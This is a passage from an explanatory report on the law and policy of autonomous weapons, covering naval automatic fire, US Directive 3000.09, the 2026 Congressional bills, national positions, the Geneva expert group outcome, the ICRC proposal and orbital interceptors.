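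The assessment goes out of date sooner when traffic moves faster. Suppose a captain checks everything within 40 kilometres and then activates a rule. An airliner flying at 250 metres a second crosses that circle in at most 5 minutes and 20 seconds, and a merchant ship at 15 knots takes just under three hours. The check therefore doesn't cover any airliner passing through six minutes later, and after three hours the same is true of merchant ships passing through.

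A judgement about a category, such as low, fast objects closing on the ship, can stay valid long after it is made. A decision made in advance to fire on that category can therefore satisfy the duty of distinction if the category itself excludes civilians. If the rule is safe only because the captain knew which aircraft were in the air, someone has to keep checking which aircraft are there.

The duty to cancel an attack is harder to reconcile with automatic fire, because it applies when a mistake "becomes apparent", and no mistake can become apparent if nobody is watching. A reading under which the duty then never arises would reward a navy for not looking, and it fits poorly with the duty to take feasible precautions. Posting a sailor at the firing key is feasible on a crewed ship but may not be for a vehicle deep underwater, whose compliance with the law would then depend almost entirely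 on the limits its operators set before it dived.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Its best-known requirement is that designers let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. The directive also doesn't require a person to control the weapon by hand. The primer cites a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning may differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. The directive's requirement for human judgement means a broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. An Aegis captain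 who approves a narrow rule and activates it during a raid would very probably meet that requirement.

A Pentagon official gave a stricter account of the directive in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an article by the Washington news outlet NOTUS, saying that under it an operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive contains no such rule, and it explicitly provides for weapons that an operator only supervises.

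The best guide to the 2023 changes is *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, an annotated copy by Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original. The phrase on human judgement did not change. The older text limited only how long a weapon could keep engaging targets, and the new one also limits the area. A weapon that can't stay within its limits must stop or get input from an operator. The new text also softens the testing requirement. Testing once had to "ensure" that weapons work as intended and now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do.

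Autonomous weapons need a senior review on top of the ordinary checks. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development, and senior officials must approve it again before the forces field it. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. If engineers substantially change the algorithms or the intended targets, the weapon must go through the review again.

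Most of the weapons described here don't need that review, because the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or mass attack. The target must be "materiel", meaning equipment, which can have people inside it. Until 2023 the weapon also had to be in the same place as the people it protected, so that someone could walk over and shut it down. A revision that year dropped this condition for networked weapons.

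### A looser rule for empty ships

To be exempt on a crewed ship, a weapon must be for "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". Scharre noticed that the exemption for uncrewed vessels omits this phrase and covers supervised weapons used simply "for defending" them.

Under that line, the Navy could put an automatic weapon on an uncrewed ship and set it to fire at an approaching patrol boat with sailors aboard, without any senior review, as long as an operator supervised it. A similar weapon on a crewed destroyer would be exempt only if it was used to intercept an attack. The looser wording for ships with no crew to protect may be an accident of drafting, since the directive gives no reason for it. The law of war and the rules of engagement still apply to exempt weapons.

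Another exemption covers autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, and it does not mention supervision. It might cover a satellite that automatically jams another satellite.

### The rewrite and the bills in Congress

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the memorandum that ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days. That deadline fell on 3 September, in the last week of the Geneva expert talks. The memorandum also requires a review every year after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

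Senator Gallego of Arizona, a former Marine, objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later (Gallego, 2026). The memorandum aimed to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and Gallego feared that weaker reviews would lead to attacks on friendly forces and civilians. His most original worry was that an enemy would have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an accident on an ally's territory, because the United States could lose its bases there as a result. He also asked whether allies had been told about autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory.

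Michael Horowitz, whom the Pentagon put in charge of updating the directive in 2022, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the armed forces to prioritize reliability in the weapons they deploy, but he still wanted Congress to require by law that a human decide on the use of force.

On 10 June, the U.S. Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft rules on AI and autonomous weapons. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the main requirements. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The weapon must keep records of why it selected a target. The Pentagon would have to build a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would be close to a count of mistaken shots, which nobody has published for ships. The draft would also direct the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy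 and AI.

The draft would forbid using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. That would outlaw the computer-run "dead hand" that Lowther and McGiffin proposed in 2019. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have banned AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, but this draft would not. Its nuclear clause also does not cover a pre-set counterattack with conventional missiles.

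Most of the committee's language follows a bill by two Democrats, Coons and Reed (2026), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. Its exceptions deserve a close reading:

| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Coons–Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| What exempt weapons escape | The senior review | The bill's main policy, its human-judgement requirement and its reviews |
| Supervised defence against sudden or mass attack | Only "local defense" of crewed platforms and staffed bases | Any interception of such an attack |
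| Supervised defence of uncrewed vessels | Exempt | Exempt |
| Weapons that nobody monitors continuously | No special exemption | Exempt if the defence secretary finds them safer and no defence committee objects within 30 days |

Without the word "local", the exception for defence against sudden or mass attack would seem to cover Golden Dome's orbital interceptors, provided an operator supervised them. The bill separately bans lethal force by autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", and the exceptions do not apply to that ban. The ban is a real safeguard against automatic fire on crewed ships, but it does little to restrict interceptors, which are meant to destroy objects with nobody aboard. The committee may have changed these exceptions before it adopted the text.

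The House version would require the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind, but it leaves the details to the department. Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate's language would become law.

By early December 2026, neither a revised directive nor a final law seems to have appeared. The defence secretary must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, but no law requires the Pentagon to publish the new text that quickly. Until the Pentagon publishes a new version, outsiders can judge only the 2023 one.

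One dispute behind the bills was between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, and had little to do with ships. Anthropic had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

### British, Chinese and Russian positions

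Since 2022, Britain's stated policy has been that weapons that identify, select and attack targets need human involvement suited to the context. British warships carry Phalanx, a gun system that can fire automatically, so the policy evidently doesn't require a person to approve every shot. In September 2026 the British delegation welcomed the expert group's report and wanted a new mandate with broad support, but did not call for a treaty.

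China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them extremely narrowly. A paper it gave the Geneva group that year listed five features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that the weapon learns and expands its own abilities. A ship's gun that has an off switch and follows fixed rules has neither of these features. A ban using China's definition would still allow nearly all weapons at sea, including guns of this kind on China's own warships.

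Russia opposes new rules more openly than any other state. It told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for extra restrictions, according to the United Nations transcript. It accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. It also argued that autonomous weapons can reduce harm to civilians in war. The US government made much the same argument in a 2018 paper, reasoning that automated targeting can be more accurate.

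### The report of 4 September

The Geneva expert group had three years to agree on "elements" of a possible instrument. It adopted its report by consensus, officially on Friday 4 September but actually early the next morning, after the chair proposed stopping the clock. The report characterises the weapons, affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply. Articles of War's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes earlier efforts by several states to secure binding language on human control throughout a weapon's life.

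Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and some others insisted on cuts to the text negotiated at the UN talks. The final text no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also covers only humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts covered international law in general.

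A day and a half before the end of the session, the chair removed a paragraph from the December 2025 draft under which states were not to make, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot comply with the law. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal.

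The missing words on predictability make little difference for a ship's gun with fixed rules, because its behaviour is easy to predict. The omission of design and development matters more for submerged vehicles and satellites, because their designers choose what happens when the link fails.

The delegations also disagreed about whether the characterisation should mention lethal force. South Korea wanted it to, to meet other governments' concerns. Panama objected that humanitarian law also protects people from injury and civilian objects from damage. Limiting the characterisation to lethal systems could have excluded guns that fire only at missiles, because they are not meant to kill anyone. The chair's closing statement included any system with the relevant capability, so these guns still seem to be covered.

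Türkiye joined the consensus with reservations. It said the references to human control create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct control. If other governments read the text the same way, it changes very little. According to an article in Articles of War, a law-of-war site at West Point, the group's report does little more than repeat existing law.

### Who wanted what in November

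The report went to the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which met from 16 to 20 November and ended early on the 21st. The main positions beforehand were:

| Who | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | Negotiations on new rules |
| ICRC, Human Rights Watch, Stop Killer Robots | A binding treaty, with negotiations starting at once |
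| France | Negotiations if possible, or any mandate that all could accept |
| Switzerland | A binding instrument, perhaps combined with political commitments |
| India | More time for discussion, and no stigma on the technology |
| China | A next step that everybody could accept |
| United States | Several more years of expert work on how existing law applies |
| Türkiye | No step towards a binding treaty |
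| Russia | More discussion, no new restrictions |

By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties (55 per cent). In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee's call for a negotiated instrument. But the convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

The conference gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument. Some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing Swiss radio and television. Whether the instrument should be binding is still undecided, and the group may make a recommendation. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but also a glass half full or half empty, WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*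 reported. The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

The mandate to produce an instrument is a step forward from the previous one, which was only to produce elements. But the United States and Russia both opposed binding rules, and either can still block them in 2028.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the convention, as governments frustrated by the need for consensus did with the bans on anti-personnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). The United States, Russia and China have joined neither ban. A treaty on automatic fire without them would leave out many of the ships it was meant for and nearly all of the armed satellites, though it might still put some pressure on the three countries.

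### Military by nature

The ICRC's proposal is the most specific under discussion. It would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents a person. It would restrict all others to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as missiles and warships.

The reasoning is that a soldier, unlike a missile, may surrender or be wounded between the weapon's activation and its strike, and the weapon may not detect this. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not create a serious risk of unlawful attacks.

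A warship stays a warship too, but the sailors inside can be wounded or try to surrender, as soldiers can. The proposal would bar a machine from firing at one sailor on a pier but allow it to sink a frigate with 200 aboard. This is consistent with naval law, which has always treated the ship as the target, but it is a weaker answer to people who object to a machine deciding to kill.

The restriction also has an awkward effect on small boats. A speedboat packed with explosives was built as a civilian boat and has become a military objective through its use. Read strictly, the proposal would forbid a destroyer from firing on it automatically, even seconds before it hits, while allowing automatic fire at a warship 100 kilometres away. It would also forbid automatic fire at a shop-bought drone carrying a grenade. The ICRC might answer that a person ought to look first because harmless speedboats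 and drones are common, an argument that is partly persuasive in the Gulf.

Compare which targets each text would leave to a supervised automatic weapon:

| Target | US exemption, crewed ship | US exemption, uncrewed ship | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming anti-ship missile | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Empty speedboat with explosives, closing fast | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Crewed warship that has just fired | Probably not | Possibly, if it still threatens the vessel | Yes |
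| Commercial satellite relaying an army's orders | No | No | No |

In the American columns, "yes" means the weapon needs no senior review. Combining the American test of purpose for crewed ships with the ICRC's test of the target's nature would limit automatic fire to incoming military weapons. Such a rule would protect the frigate's crew and still let a destroyer stop a missile, but the speedboat would remain a problem.

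The agreed text neither limits targets to objects that are military by nature nor bans targeting people. In the December draft, states were to restrict the weapons to "military objects" within a defined perimeter. By July the limit on objects was gone, and the ICRC asked unsuccessfully for it to be restored.

### Old guns and new orbits

The Geneva characterisation seems to cover even a 1980 Phalanx, but this would require few changes from a navy. The December 2025 draft proposed limits on targets, duration, area and the number of engagements, a way to deactivate the weapon in time, trained operators and measures against automation bias. A well-run Aegis ship already does most of this. It would be harder to meet these requirements with a gun left in automatic mode for weeks in a crowded strait.

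The characterisation is not limited to weapons on Earth. It would fit an interceptor that identifies, selects and engages a missile from orbit as well as it fits a ship's gun. But the delegates seem not to have had space in mind. The field manual that a UN research institute prepared for them covers scenarios in the air, on land and at sea, according to the meeting page of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

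The convention applies only in armed conflict, so it would not cover an escort satellite that rammed an intruder in peacetime, even though the ramming might start a conflict. It is also unclear whether a jammer "engages" a target as the text uses the word.

The American directive also fits weapons in orbit poorly. A boost-phase interceptor protects cities thousands of kilometres away, which is hardly "local defense", so one with an automatic mode would probably need the senior review. Lawyers could dispute whether a satellite is one of the "vehicles" that supervised weapons may defend without that review.

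The separate UN talks on space security have focused on which weapons states may test or put in orbit. In 2008 China and Russia proposed a treaty, revised in 2014, that would ban placing any weapon in space. It would prohibit Golden Dome's space-based interceptors whether a person or a machine fired them. The United States objects that nobody could verify compliance and that the treaty ignores anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground, which China and Russia have both tested.

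The United States promised in 2022 to stop destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from Earth, and 155 states supported a General Assembly resolution that year calling on others to do the same. China and Russia voted against it. The pledge does not cover interceptors launched from orbit. A UN working group on responsible behaviour in space ended in 2023 without an agreed report, and its successor has until 2028 to finish its work.

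None of these proposals covers whether a person must decide before a satellite fires. The Geneva group is discussing that question for weapons in general, and its new mandate allows it to include weapons in orbit if a government raises the subject. The United States, which is building the interceptors, would have to agree.
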